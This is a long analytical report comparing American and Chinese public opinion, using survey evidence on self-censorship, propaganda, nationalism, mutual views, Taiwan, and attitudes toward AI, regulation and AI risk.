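*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) reports four list experiments, which found that people overstated their support by 16 to 22 points. The 2019 published version raised this to 25 points for confidence in the central government. *Support for government in China*, by the anthropologist Jason Hickel, gives their indirect estimate as 66 percent, which implies that about 91 percent expressed confidence when asked directly.

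Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang surveyed 1,602 internet users in spring 2018, soon after China abolished presidential term limits. For a study published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick surveyed about 2,000 people in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province.

| Researchers | Subject | Asked directly | List experiment |
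|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Confidence in the central government | About 91% | 66% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in the central government | 90% | 77% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in local government | 72% | 67% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Abolishing the presidential term limit | 60% | About 37% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick (June) | Xi's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
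| Carter, Carter and Schick (June) | The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| Carter, Carter and Schick (June) | China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

The term-limit figures leave out people who gave a neutral answer when asked directly.

The studies disagree partly because they asked about three different opinions: trust in the central government, support for Xi and the belief that China's system is the best. Nicholson and Huang suggest that real trust may also have fallen between 2012 and 2018 while the question became more sensitive. Tang's harmless statements may have given people less protection, because others could check some of them, such as whether a person attended a weekly sports match. In the online studies, people who answer surveys for a market research company may be less attentive than people talking to an interviewer.

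Carter and colleagues call their estimates an upper limit on support, because some people may have been afraid to answer honestly even in a list experiment. The estimates would be an upper limit if fear were the only source of error, but careless answers could make them too low. The results barely changed when inattentive respondents were left out, which makes that error less likely, though such checks don't catch everyone.

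The result on protest is harder to explain by people who always give the same number, because they would make fear look rarer. When asked directly, 64 percent said they wouldn't protest against the government, and only 8 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all respondents, gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents indicated that fear would stop them. But the direct question made people choose between fear and support for government policies, so some who felt both may have named support.

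Other evidence suggests that many people are sincere. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) notes that Chinese respondents don't give more politically correct answers when researchers tell them a survey is connected to the Communist Party. It measures reticence by checking whether people skip questions about the government more often than other political questions, so it can't detect people who lie instead of skipping.

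People also overstate their support for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression. People high in this trait overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which suggests that people praise it partly to be polite. The trait made no clear difference to answers about local government or the term limit.

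Researchers also disagree about which groups are most likely to hide their views. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most concealment among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. Evidence from skipped questions suggests that older people, women, people outside the Party and the lower and middle classes conceal more. Carter and colleagues found signs that ethnic minorities conceal more than the Han majority. Because these findings conflict, nobody can reliably correct a survey by adjusting the answers of particular groups.

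Most Chinese people probably trust the central government, since all these estimates are above 60 percent. But direct questions seem to overstate support, by anywhere from a few points to about 35. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor found an average overstatement of 14 points across 21 studies of authoritarian countries, so the problem isn't unique to China.

### Did schools form the views?

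People may sincerely support the government because of what it taught them. Researchers had an unusual chance to measure this because Chinese provinces introduced new high school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. The new books said more about the rule of law, presented political participation as orderly only under Party leadership, and warned that markets left alone cause waste and inequality.

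Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students in 2013 for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They compared students who had started high school just before and just after their province changed textbooks, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups in provinces that didn't change at that time. For example, if trust in officials rose by 0.3 points between two year groups where the textbooks changed and by 0.1 points where they didn't, the estimated effect of the textbooks would be 0.2 points (these numbers are invented). This method removes lasting differences between provinces and trends that affected the whole country.

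Students who used the new books trusted officials more, thought China was more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The effects were about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. For the typical question, the books persuaded about 8 percent of the students who would otherwise not have held the government's preferred view. The effects had not obviously faded one to three years after students left school.

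The textbooks didn't change everything the government wanted them to. They had no significant effect on national or ethnic identity, and attitudes to the environment moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one the government wanted. The textbooks also didn't change students' trust in people in general or in private institutions such as banks, so the greater trust in officials wasn't part of a general rise in trust.

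Some students may simply have learned what they were supposed to say. But 65 percent were willing to rate their trust in local government at 3 or lower on a five-point scale. The low response rate of 18.6 percent is another concern. A follow-up survey of 347 students who had ignored the first one found effects in the same direction for 8 of 12 groups of questions, but quite different results on whether ordinary people can choose good leaders.

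The effects look small compared with the gap of half a standard deviation between Chinese and American ratings of their own democracies. But the study compares two Party-approved curricula, so it can't show what students would think if the Party had never controlled their schools. A whole childhood of political education could have a much larger effect.

### What happens when students can read uncensored news?

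Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of censorship more directly. They recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in 2015 and set aside the 331 who already used software to get around the government's internet controls. They gave a random two-thirds of the others free access to such software for 18 months. For the first four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer found in the Chinese edition of The New York Times.

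Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 53 percent of students given access without encouragement activated the software, and fewer than 5 percent of its active users regularly read foreign news sites. Students encouraged with paid quizzes spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the Times site while the quizzes ran, and most of the increase in reading lasted after the payments stopped.

By the final survey, 13 months after the encouragement ended, these students differed from the others in several ways:

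- Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a fall of about a fifth.
- They rated the government's economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower.
- They were more likely to say that China's political and economic systems needed fundamental change, and that living in a democratic society was important to them.
- The share planning to study abroad was 13.5 points higher, against 21 percent among the others.

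They were no more likely to report taking part in protests or voting in local elections.

These are large effects for a few minutes of reading a week. Chen and Yang estimate that, on the typical question, uncensored news persuaded about 45 percent of readers who didn't already hold the more critical view. But the students kept their access until shortly before the final survey, so the study can't show whether their new opinions would last if they went back to censored news.

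Most of the changes were in beliefs about facts and in judgments of the government. The closest to a change in values was that students placed more importance on living in a democracy. Their beliefs also didn't always become more accurate. Students who read foreign news predicted a much lower Shanghai stock index for the end of 2017 than the others did, and the others were closer to the actual result. So we can't treat the readers' new opinions as what Chinese people would think if they knew all the facts.

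Fear probably doesn't explain much of this. In a list experiment at the start of the study, 69.7 percent of students indirectly indicated that they did not completely trust the central government, and 68.9 percent said so when asked directly. But students at a liberal university may speak more freely than most Chinese people, and admitting to less than complete trust is easier than admitting to opposition.

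The experiment also suggests that ending censorship wouldn't by itself transform public opinion. Students hardly looked for foreign news until someone paid them to, and they passed on little of what they learned. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it too.

Newer experiments confirm that both government messages and criticism can persuade people. *Political fact checking and its effects on public attitudes* (Xiang and Neo), a survey experiment with 2,236 people, found that misleadingly positive news about the economy and air pollution benefited the government. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people short videos about a proposed public security law. Nationalist videos reduced the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8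 percentage points (42 percent), while critical videos raised it by 6.6 points (58 percent). Such effects may fade, since a reaction to one video isn't a settled opinion.

Recent research in China found that people's political preferences remained stable under sustained control of information. This counts against the idea that the government can change opinions at will. But it doesn't show what people would think without the controls, since their opinions may be stable because the information they receive hardly changes.

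### Questions that surveys leave out

Missing answers are a problem even if respondents are honest. Haslett and colleagues note that parts of wave 7 of the World Values Survey lack Chinese responses, including some questions about security and political regimes. But Chinese respondents did choose between freedom and security and gave their views on democracy and strong leaders.

Researchers also avoid subjects that could get a survey stopped. Cantoni and colleagues asked nothing about multi-party elections, the Communist Party itself or criticism of China's top leaders, which they describe as taboo. Political pressure forced Chen and Yang to cut short recruitment at one of the universities in their study. According to China Leadership Monitor, academic surveys have continued since the 1980s, but conditions for them have tightened under Xi. The online studies of Xi and the term limit show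 that a taboo in one kind of survey may not apply in another.

Missing questions probably don't distort the average cultural distance between the countries much. If a tenth of the questions were missing, and the distance were 0.30 on those and 0.15 on the rest, the true average would be 0.165. But the missing questions could matter a great deal for predicting how Chinese citizens would use power, because they are often about power. We can't assume that the missing answers would resemble American ones, or that they would be the opposite.

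### How far do these problems reach?

Political fear is unlikely to explain most answers about family, hard work or divorce, because the government has little reason to punish any common view of them. Religion is a partial exception because the Party requires its members to be atheists. Some believers may hide their faith, so the two countries may differ somewhat less over God than the surveys show. Schools and the media can also shape nonpolitical values, though in the textbook study even a deliberate attempt to change attitudes to the environment failed.

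Answers about the choice between freedom and security are more vulnerable to concealment. Over 90 percent of Chinese respondents chose security, against about 30 percent of Americans. Suppose 25 points of the Chinese figure came from people who privately preferred freedom, as much concealment as the online studies found for support of the government. Chinese respondents would still favour security by about two to one, but the gap between the countries would fall from more than 60 points to about 40.

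Americans misreport too, usually to avoid disapproval rather than punishment. Researchers have used list experiments to uncover hidden racism in the American South. If some Americans also hide their dislike of homosexual neighbours, the real difference between the two countries on that question is smaller than it looks. The countries' errors don't necessarily cancel out, because people in each country hide different things.

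American media also persuade people, but apparently less. Cantoni and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News persuaded 3 to 8 percent of the viewers who could be persuaded. Chen and Yang cite an experiment in which free subscriptions to partisan newspapers did not change Americans' knowledge or political opinions. One likely reason is that Americans have already heard the other side, while a Chinese student who opens a foreign newspaper may be reading a rival account for the first time. American schools also teach children to value their country's political system, but no single party controls both the schools and the news.

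Everyone learns values from parents, teachers and the people around them, so a value can be taught and still be real. The test that matters for the long run is whether people would keep a value after hearing the best arguments against it. Chinese trust in the government looks fragile by that test, at least among Beijing students. There is much weaker evidence that deeper values, such as putting security before freedom, are fragile, because neither experiment measured whether that choice changed. Emigrants who have left the Party's schools and media provide another test, though people who choose to leave may have been different from the start.

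If the Party stays in power and keeps control of what people learn, even views that depend on that control could last for a very long time. AI could help the Party keep control by making censorship cheaper and propaganda more persuasive. But a difference in views that survives only because a government maintains it is mainly a reason to worry about that government, and is weak evidence of what Chinese citizens would want if they were free to make up their own minds.

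## How do the two publics regard their own nation and foreigners?

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and China about 17 percent. If either country set the course of the future, most of the people affected would be foreigners. The outcome would therefore depend on how much that country's people care about foreigners, as well as on how they want to live at home.

Nationalism covers several attitudes that don't always go together. People can be proud of their country without thinking it better than others. People who think their country is the best may still wish other countries well, and someone who takes little pride in their own country may detest a particular rival. Pride is the least worrying of these attitudes for outsiders.

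### Pride, superiority and willingness to fight

In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, more than four in five people in both the United States and China said they were very or quite proud of their nationality. Almost 90 percent of Chinese respondents to the survey felt close to their country, including 37 percent who felt very close.

The gap is wider on war. About 89 percent of Chinese and 60 percent of Americans said they would be willing to fight for their country (*d* ≈ 1). But the question doesn't specify what kind of war. Chinese people learn at school about Japan's invasion of China, so they may picture defending their homes, while Americans may picture another war overseas. Among China's neighbours, willingness ranges from 96 percent in Vietnam to 13 percent in Japan, so history seems to affect the answers at least as much as love of country does.

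Belief in national superiority is harder to compare. In 2012 the political scientists Wenfang Tang and Benjamin Darr compared a 2008 survey of China with a 2003 survey of other countries and found that Chinese nationalism was among the strongest in the world. In 2023, about one in five Americans told Pew that the United States stands above all other countries, and about half called it one of the greatest, along with some others. These surveys are too old or too different from each other to show how large the gap is today.

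### Trust in foreigners

About 70 percent of Americans in wave 7 said they trusted people of another nationality at least somewhat, compared with fewer than 20 percent of Chinese. If trust follows a bell curve in each country, the gap between the countries (*d*) is at least 1.3, which is larger than the gaps on attitude scales of individualism and collectivism.

This is surprising, because Chinese respondents were much more likely than Americans to say that most people can be trusted. In 2011 Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared answers about "most people" with answers about particular groups. They found that people in China and other countries with a Confucian heritage tend to think of a narrower circle of people when they hear "most people". So the high Chinese figure for general trust is probably weak evidence of attitudes to foreigners.

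Someone can distrust foreigners, though, and still think that their suffering matters. Most Chinese people have had little chance to find out how trustworthy foreigners are, since foreigners make up less than 0.1 percent of China's population. Some Americans may also claim more trust than they feel because they don't want to sound prejudiced.

Experiments with money come closer to measuring concern. In a 2021 study by Angelo Romano and colleagues, more than 18,000 people in 42 countries decided how much money to give a partner, who would receive double that amount. People nearly everywhere gave more to compatriots than to foreigners, and the strength of this preference varied little between countries. Favouring one's own nation may therefore be a common human tendency more than a Chinese or American one. But the stakes were small, and people may behave differently when helping foreigners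 is expensive.

### Chinese views of the United States

The most recent detailed evidence comes from China Pulse, a survey project run by Emory University and the Carter Center, an American non-profit. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports on a pilot survey of 1,428 people in July and August 2025 and a main survey of 2,506 between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026. A Chinese company recruited the participants from its panel of regular respondents, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and region. The quotas didn't cover education or income, and people who join such panels may be unusual in other ways.

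Respondents rated their feelings toward the United States from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). The average was 37 in the summer and 34 in the later survey. The share who called the United States a threat to China's national security rose from 61 to 73 percent.

Zeller and colleagues asked Chinese respondents who saw the United States as a threat where the threat came from. Of these, 83 percent cited Taiwan and 80 percent cited America's international economic influence, but only 31 percent cited political values such as democracy and human rights. That last group is less than a quarter of everyone surveyed. Most Chinese hostility to the United States therefore seems to be about power, territory and trade, and could exist even if the two countries had identical values.

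Despite the hostility, three quarters of respondents said the two countries shared interests in trade, 71 percent in global security and 68 percent in technological innovation. On visas, 40 percent wanted China to match American restrictions on Chinese students and workers, while 32 percent would keep China's current policy and 28 percent would encourage more Americans to come.

A telephone survey that used randomly chosen mobile numbers had similar results. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports that only 17 percent of 1,002 adults called the United States a friend of China in the spring of 2025. As with other political answers in China, some may not have been frank, but it isn't obvious which way this would bias the results, because the government criticizes American policy but also says it wants good relations.

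### American views of China

Most Americans, in turn, view China unfavourably. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report that 71 percent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of China in March 2026 and 27 percent a favourable one. The table shows selected years from Pew's surveys.

| Date | Method | Favourable | Unfavourable |
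|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Phone | 43% | 35% |
| 2011 | Phone | 52% | 36% |
| 2014 | Phone | 35% | 55% |
| 2017 | Phone | 43% | 47% |
| 2019 | Phone | 26% | 60% |
| Early 2020 | Phone | 27% | 66% |
| Early 2020 | Online | 19% | 79% |
| 2023 | Online | 14% | 83% |
| 2025 | Online | 21% | 77% |
| 2026 | Online | 27% | 71% |

The two surveys from early 2020 differ by 8 points, probably in part because people give politer answers to an interviewer than on a screen. So the 27 percent from 2026 may reflect a warmer public than the 27 percent from 2020. In either series, though, opinion is much less stable than one would expect of a deep value. A majority of Americans liked China in 2011, but fewer than one in six did in 2023.

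*As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that Americans gave China an average rating of 39 in July 2026, up from 26 in 2024, on a scale like the one in China Pulse. The two publics are thus about equally cool toward each other. Democrats gave China an average of 45 and Republicans 31, a gap almost three times as large as the one between American and Chinese ratings of each other.

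Americans are unusually negative about China by world standards. Among the 37 publics in Silver, Schulman and colleagues' *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026), only Indians, Israelis and Japanese viewed China less favourably than Americans did, and the median share with a favourable view was 51 percent.

Some of the American dislike of China depends on beliefs about what China wants. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 78 percent of Americans said China wants to play a dominant role in the world, compared with 41 percent of Chinese in the 2025 phone survey. This is a disagreement about facts, in which Americans may be overestimating China's ambitions or Chinese respondents may be understating them.

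### Is Chinese nationalism rising?

In a 2017 paper, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested whether Chinese nationalism is growing, especially among the young, as many Western journalists and officials assume. He used the Beijing Area Study, a recurring survey of the city's residents that began in 1998. Its questions included whether people would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, whether China is better than most countries, and whether people should support their government even when it is wrong.

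Johnston found no continuous rise in Chinese nationalism up to 2015, and most of his measures of it had fallen since about 2009. Younger people were less nationalistic than older people, as ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* also describes. His data come from Beijing, which isn't typical of China, but The China Project's *Do we really need to worry so much about Chinese nationalism?* reports that he found consistent results in nationwide surveys. His data end before the trade war and the pandemic.

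People can also favour a tougher foreign policy without being more nationalistic. For a 2019 paper, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss examined five surveys of Chinese attitudes and found more hawks than doves. Younger people were perhaps more hawkish than older ones, even if they identified no more strongly with the nation. Internet users and elites were more hawkish still. If the officials and engineers closest to decisions about AI resemble those elites, surveys of the whole public will understate how hawkish they are.

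Later evidence on young people is mixed. In both the phone survey and the main China Pulse survey, younger people were somewhat warmer toward the United States than older people. That doesn't contradict Weiss, since someone can feel warmly toward the United States and also want China to have a stronger navy.

Nationalism in China is not confined to one political camp. Pan and Xu's online respondents who favoured democratic institutions tended to be less nationalistic, but Zhong's *Why Do Chinese Democrats Tend to Be More Nationalistic* (2020) found the opposite in urban China. A more democratic China might therefore be no friendlier to foreigners.

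Chinese social media gives a more alarming impression than the surveys. The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* reports that survey respondents were less emotional than the internet and media coverage suggest. We would expect this gap if angry people post more and censors delete criticism of the government more readily than insults to foreigners. Online posts may still matter for AI, since language models are trained on them.

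### Force, cooperation and aid

Taiwan is the likeliest cause of a war between the two countries. In the main China Pulse survey, 38 percent agreed that China should not use force to unify with Taiwan under any circumstances, and slightly more disagreed. *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (2026), by Zeller, Sexton and Liu, also reports what people would support if Taiwan formally declared independence:

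- 81 percent supported limited operations against offshore islands.
- 62 percent supported economic sanctions.
- 32 percent supported a full-scale attack.

An earlier survey, reported in *Assessing public support for (non)peaceful unification with Taiwan* (2024), found more support for all-out war, at 55 percent, although very few respondents rejected every option except war. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the later survey's lower figure doesn't prove that people have become more peaceful.

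Many people who are willing to use force against Taiwan don't seem to want it for its own sake. In China Pulse, 86 percent favoured closer cultural ties with Taiwan, and twice as many people agreed as disagreed that force would only make matters worse. But richer and better-educated respondents were less likely to rule force out. A quarter of the highest earners ruled it out, compared with 54 percent of the lowest earners, though both groups were small.

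Americans are also reluctant to fight over Taiwan. Kafura reports that 38 percent would favor sending American troops if China invaded, down from 52 percent in 2021. Comparing the American and Chinese answers can't show which public is more warlike, because Americans were asked about defending another society, while Chinese respondents were asked about taking control of territory they regard as their own.

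The two publics look more alike on cooperation. Given two options, 57 percent of Americans preferred friendly cooperation with China and 40 percent preferred limiting its power. The Chinese phone survey included a third option, a mixture of both, which 61 percent chose. Another 23 percent chose cooperation, and 15 percent chose limiting American power. Among people who chose either cooperation or limiting the other country's power, about 60 percent in each country chose cooperation.

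About eight in ten Americans told Pew in 2025 that they supported sending medicine and food to people in developing countries. Comparable Chinese figures are scarce. Green-Riley (2024) found that Chinese people with authoritarian social values were less enthusiastic about international cooperation in general than nationalists were. A preference for obedience and conformity at home may therefore be a better warning sign of weak support for cooperation than patriotism is.

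Across 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 percent of people said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 percent for China (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*). These answers are about governments rather than citizens, and the United States has had more power to interfere, but they give people in third countries little reason to assume that American leadership would be gentler.

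### Values or reactions to the news?

Some of these attitudes change within weeks. The Chinese phone survey was under way when the two governments announced a trade deal on 12 May 2025. The share of respondents who called the United States a friend rose from 13 percent before the announcement to 20 percent after it, and support for friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. People who answered early may have differed from those who answered late, and with so few respondents, chance could explain part of the change. Still, both answers moved in the direction one would expect after a trade deal.

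Opposition to force against Taiwan also fell quickly. In the 2024 poll reported by The Star's *Most mainland Chinese citizens oppose use of force to unify with Taiwan* (2025), 55 percent opposed it under any circumstances. The figure was 51 percent in the summer of 2025 and 38 percent a few months later. With random samples of the size used in the last two surveys, chance would rarely produce a fall of more than about 3 points, though slight changes in wording may have contributed to the 13-point fall. Over the same months, warmth toward Taiwan rose from 57 to 62, so the greater willingness to use force didn't come from growing dislike.

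American opinion can move just as fast. The share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 35 to 25 percent between January and March 2022, around the time Russia invaded Ukraine, perhaps because China looked less threatening next to Russia. A year later, the share was back up to 38 percent.

Official messages also have some influence on public opinion. In *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) gave Chinese respondents descriptions of international disputes and varied what the government said. According to PoliSciData's summary, respondents disapproved when the government threatened force and then did nothing, but they approved of vague threats even when nothing followed. They also approved more of restraint when the government presented it as a path to future success. The same public could support either a tough policy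 or a patient one, depending partly on how its leaders explained it.

But people don't adopt every attitude their leaders promote. Brookings' *Chinese citizens affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross strait conflict* notes that 44 percent of Chinese respondents called Taiwan's current government a friend, although Beijing describes Taiwan's president as a separatist. In July 2026, most of Donald Trump's core supporters still wanted to limit China's power, after Trump had turned toward cooperation.

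Views of particular countries therefore resemble passing opinions more than values, and we shouldn't expect today's hostility to last for centuries. Low Chinese trust in foreigners looks more durable, since it appeared in both the data behind the 2011 study and the 2018 interviews. The general preference for compatriots may last even longer, but both peoples seem to share it. Even short-lived hostility could have permanent effects if it led to war or influenced irreversible decisions about AI.

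## What do the two publics want from AI?

Chinese people are far more enthusiastic about AI than Americans. In a poll by the market research company Ipsos in March and April 2025, 84 percent of Chinese respondents and 38 percent of Americans agreed that products and services using AI made them excited. FlowingData (2026) took these figures from *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual report on AI. When Ipsos (2026) repeated the question a year later, the figures were 83 and 33 percent. The table shows some of the other 2026 results, from about 1,000 people in each country.

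| Share who agree | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited | 83% | 33% |
| AI products make me nervous | 40% | 64% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% |
| Companies that use AI will protect my data | 73% | 34% |
| AI will improve my country's economy | 77% | 24% |
| AI will improve the job market | 55% | 18% |
| AI will improve my own job | 71% | 30% |
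| AI will probably replace my job within five years (workers only) | 52% | 25% |
| Products should have to disclose that they use AI | 86% | 82% |

The pairwise formula for cultural distance gives about 0.26 for the answers about excitement, compared with an average of 0.15 across all subjects in the World Values Survey.

Edelman, a public relations firm, found a similar gap in trust. In its main 2025 survey, 72 percent of Chinese and 32 percent of Americans trusted AI (Westcott, *The AI Trust Imperative*). When it surveyed another 1,000 people in each country in October 2025, the figures were 87 and 32 percent (Edelman, 2025). Edelman also reports that 54 percent of Chinese "embrace" the growing use of AI and 10 percent "reject" it, compared with 17 and 49 percent of Americans. Those labels are stronger than the answers people gave, because respondents chose from resistant, hesitant, comfortable,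 enthusiastic and passionate, and Edelman counted everyone who chose "hesitant" as rejecting AI.

Both companies surveyed people online. Ipsos considers its American sample representative of adults under 75, but warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the population. This probably exaggerates the gap, since people with higher incomes tend to be more positive about AI. But it can't explain the whole gap. If the sample represented only half of Chinese adults, and the other half were no more excited than Americans, the national figure would be 58 percent, still 25 points above the American one.

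Surveys with random samples confirm that Americans are wary of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five of them, and each found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Among Democrats, 56 percent were more concerned than excited, as were 49 percent of Republicans. Pew's 9 percent doesn't contradict Ipsos's 33 percent, because Ipsos let people say they were both excited and nervous.

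### Jobs, misinformation and regulation

In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to make the job market worse, compared with 25 percent of Chinese. Yet Chinese workers were twice as likely as American ones to think AI would replace their own job within five years. Perhaps they expect to find other work easily, or see replacement as relief from dull tasks.

Chinese people do worry about AI. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which 39 percent were concerned about AI displacing jobs, down from 60 percent. The most common worry, at 46 percent, was that people who relied on AI too much would lose their abilities.

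In an Ipsos survey, 54 percent of Americans and 24 percent of Chinese said AI would increase the amount of disinformation online. The two publics may have different kinds of disinformation in mind. People who trust official news may expect AI to help remove false rumours, while people who distrust it may expect AI to produce more propaganda.

Americans also have less faith in the people who run AI companies and other businesses. In an Edelman survey, 70 percent of Americans said business leaders weren't honest with employees about how many jobs AI would eliminate, compared with 39 percent of Chinese.

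Trust in government is harder to compare. In Ipsos's 2025 poll, only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country with published results. But Stanford HAI's chart of those results leaves out China. Edelman didn't ask Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, and Ipsos's 2026 results on AI in national defence and political advertisements cover every polled country except China. The American figure also depends on the wording. When Pew asked in 2025 about regulating AI effectively, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to do it and 47 percent didn't.

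Americans have low trust in the government, but in a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, more of them feared that federal regulation of AI wouldn't go far enough (41 percent) than that it would go too far (27 percent). Large majorities in both countries want companies to disclose when they use AI. These polls included few other questions about what the rules should be.

### Extreme risks and slowing down

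Most Americans take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Roser reports that in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The closest Chinese evidence comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). When students had to say what was most likely to cause human extinction, they ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This doesn't contradict the American result, since someone can be very concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction.

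The students also answered a question about pausing the development of large AI systems worldwide for at least six months, which American pollsters had asked about too. The Jamestown survey compares the results:

| Who answered | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Elite Chinese students | 35% | 43% |
| Americans (YouGov, depending on wording) | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Americans (Rethink Priorities) | 51% | 25% |

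In another Chinese survey, 27 percent supported a pause in training the most powerful systems. Americans seem more in favor of slowing down, but part of the gap may arise because the Chinese survey sampled students at top universities, while the American polls covered the whole population. The American polls also told respondents about an open letter in which technology leaders called for a pause. YouGov said more than 1,000 of them had signed it. Rethink Priorities said "some" had, and found less support.

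The students did worry about other dangers, and their greatest concern was the use of AI for surveillance. This is surprising given how many Chinese people choose security over freedom, though elite students may differ from the public. In the same survey, 61 percent thought AI wouldn't be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. So someone who opposes a pause could still support a safety agreement between the two governments.

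### Do Chinese respondents just agree more?

Chinese respondents show signs of tending to agree with any statement, which would make China look more enthusiastic about AI than it is. In the Ipsos poll, 79 percent of them said that they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway, and 52 percent said that they trusted AI tools and so didn't check the tools' output. The two figures add up to 131 percent, so at least 31 percent agreed with both statements, which are close to opposites. The American figures were 49 and 23 percent.

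In Edelman's survey, 85 percent of Chinese respondents who trusted AI also agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with 48 percent of Americans who trusted AI. The Chinese wording may have suggested that AI was everywhere rather than unwelcome, but it seems at least as likely that respondents tended to agree with whatever statement they were given. Chinese respondents also trusted every group they were asked about almost equally to tell the truth about AI, from scientists (87 percent) to online influencers (84 percent). Americans' trust in the same groups ranged from 71 percent for friends and family to 27 percent for chief executives and influencers.

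But this habit can't explain the whole gap. It would make Chinese respondents more likely to call themselves nervous as well as excited, and they were less likely than Americans to say they were nervous. Edelman also made people choose between two opposite predictions, so there was no statement to agree with. The gap remained large:

| Prediction chosen | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People like me will be left behind | 26% | 54% |
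| AI will lift people out of poverty, not force them into it | 73% | 33% |
| AI will improve most people's working lives | 71% | 40% |
| AI will bridge social divides, not widen them | 74% | 34% |

Some Chinese respondents may also have felt obliged to praise a technology their government promotes, but enough admitted to nervousness and fear for their jobs to suggest that most felt free to criticise it.

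### Growth, benefits, trust and the media

One common explanation is that Chinese people have benefited from new technology. Over the past 20 years, mobile payments, online shopping and delivery services have made daily life easier, including in remote areas, as the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) notes. During the same period, Americans argued over social media's effects on teenagers, privacy and the news. If this is right, each public expects AI to affect it much as earlier technology did.

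The pattern across countries partly supports this. In 2026, 79 percent of Indians and 74 percent of South Koreans were excited about AI, compared with 47 percent of Japanese, whose economy has grown slowly since the 1990s. But 68 percent of South Africans were excited too, even though their economy has grown slowly for more than a decade. People in poorer countries may be hopeful because they have more to gain from change, whether or not they have seen rapid growth.

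Expected personal benefit has stronger support. The share of people in Edelman's survey who expected AI to leave people like them behind fell with income in both countries:

| Income group | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 36% | 65% |
| Middle half | 25% | 50% |
| Richest quarter | 21% | 47% |

The richest Americans were more pessimistic than the poorest Chinese. Income alone can't explain this, but beliefs about who will benefit from AI might. According to ifeng, Bloomberg similarly argued that the two publics differ mainly over whether AI will benefit them and whether technology companies obey the government.

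South Koreans complicate this explanation. They were as likely as Americans to expect AI to damage the job market (55 percent), and only 36 percent trusted their data to companies that use AI, yet most were excited about AI. People can apparently look forward to AI even if they expect it to eliminate jobs, perhaps because it saves them time or because they want their country to be good at it. ifeng attributes some Chinese enthusiasm to fear of falling behind, in which case high use of AI would partly reflect pressure.

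FlowingData links the gap in excitement to trust in government regulation. Americans had little of either, and Southeast Asians had a lot of both. But only 32 percent of Japanese trusted their government to regulate AI in 2025, and they were among the least nervous people in the 2026 poll, at 31 percent. Singaporeans had the most trust, at 81 percent, and 58 percent of them were nervous. Trust in the state could still matter a lot in China, where most people trust the central government, but these polls can't show it because Chinese respondents weren't asked whether they trust their government to regulate AI.

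There is less evidence about the media. Chinese leaders consider AI critical to modernizing the country, and they control the news, so Chinese people probably see more favourable coverage than Americans do. However, when Edelman asked what would make people more enthusiastic about AI, seeing fewer stories about "AI nightmare scenarios" was the least common choice in both countries. Only 38 percent of Americans said it would help, while 64 percent said the same of seeing more evidence that AI was benefiting their country. People may underestimate how much the news affects them, though.

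### Different values or different expectations?

Someone's enthusiasm for AI depends on how much they care about the things it might change and on what they expect it to do to them. A simple model is

enthusiasm = sum over all outcomes of (importance of the outcome × expected improvement)

The importance of an outcome is a matter of values, and the expected improvement is a belief about facts.

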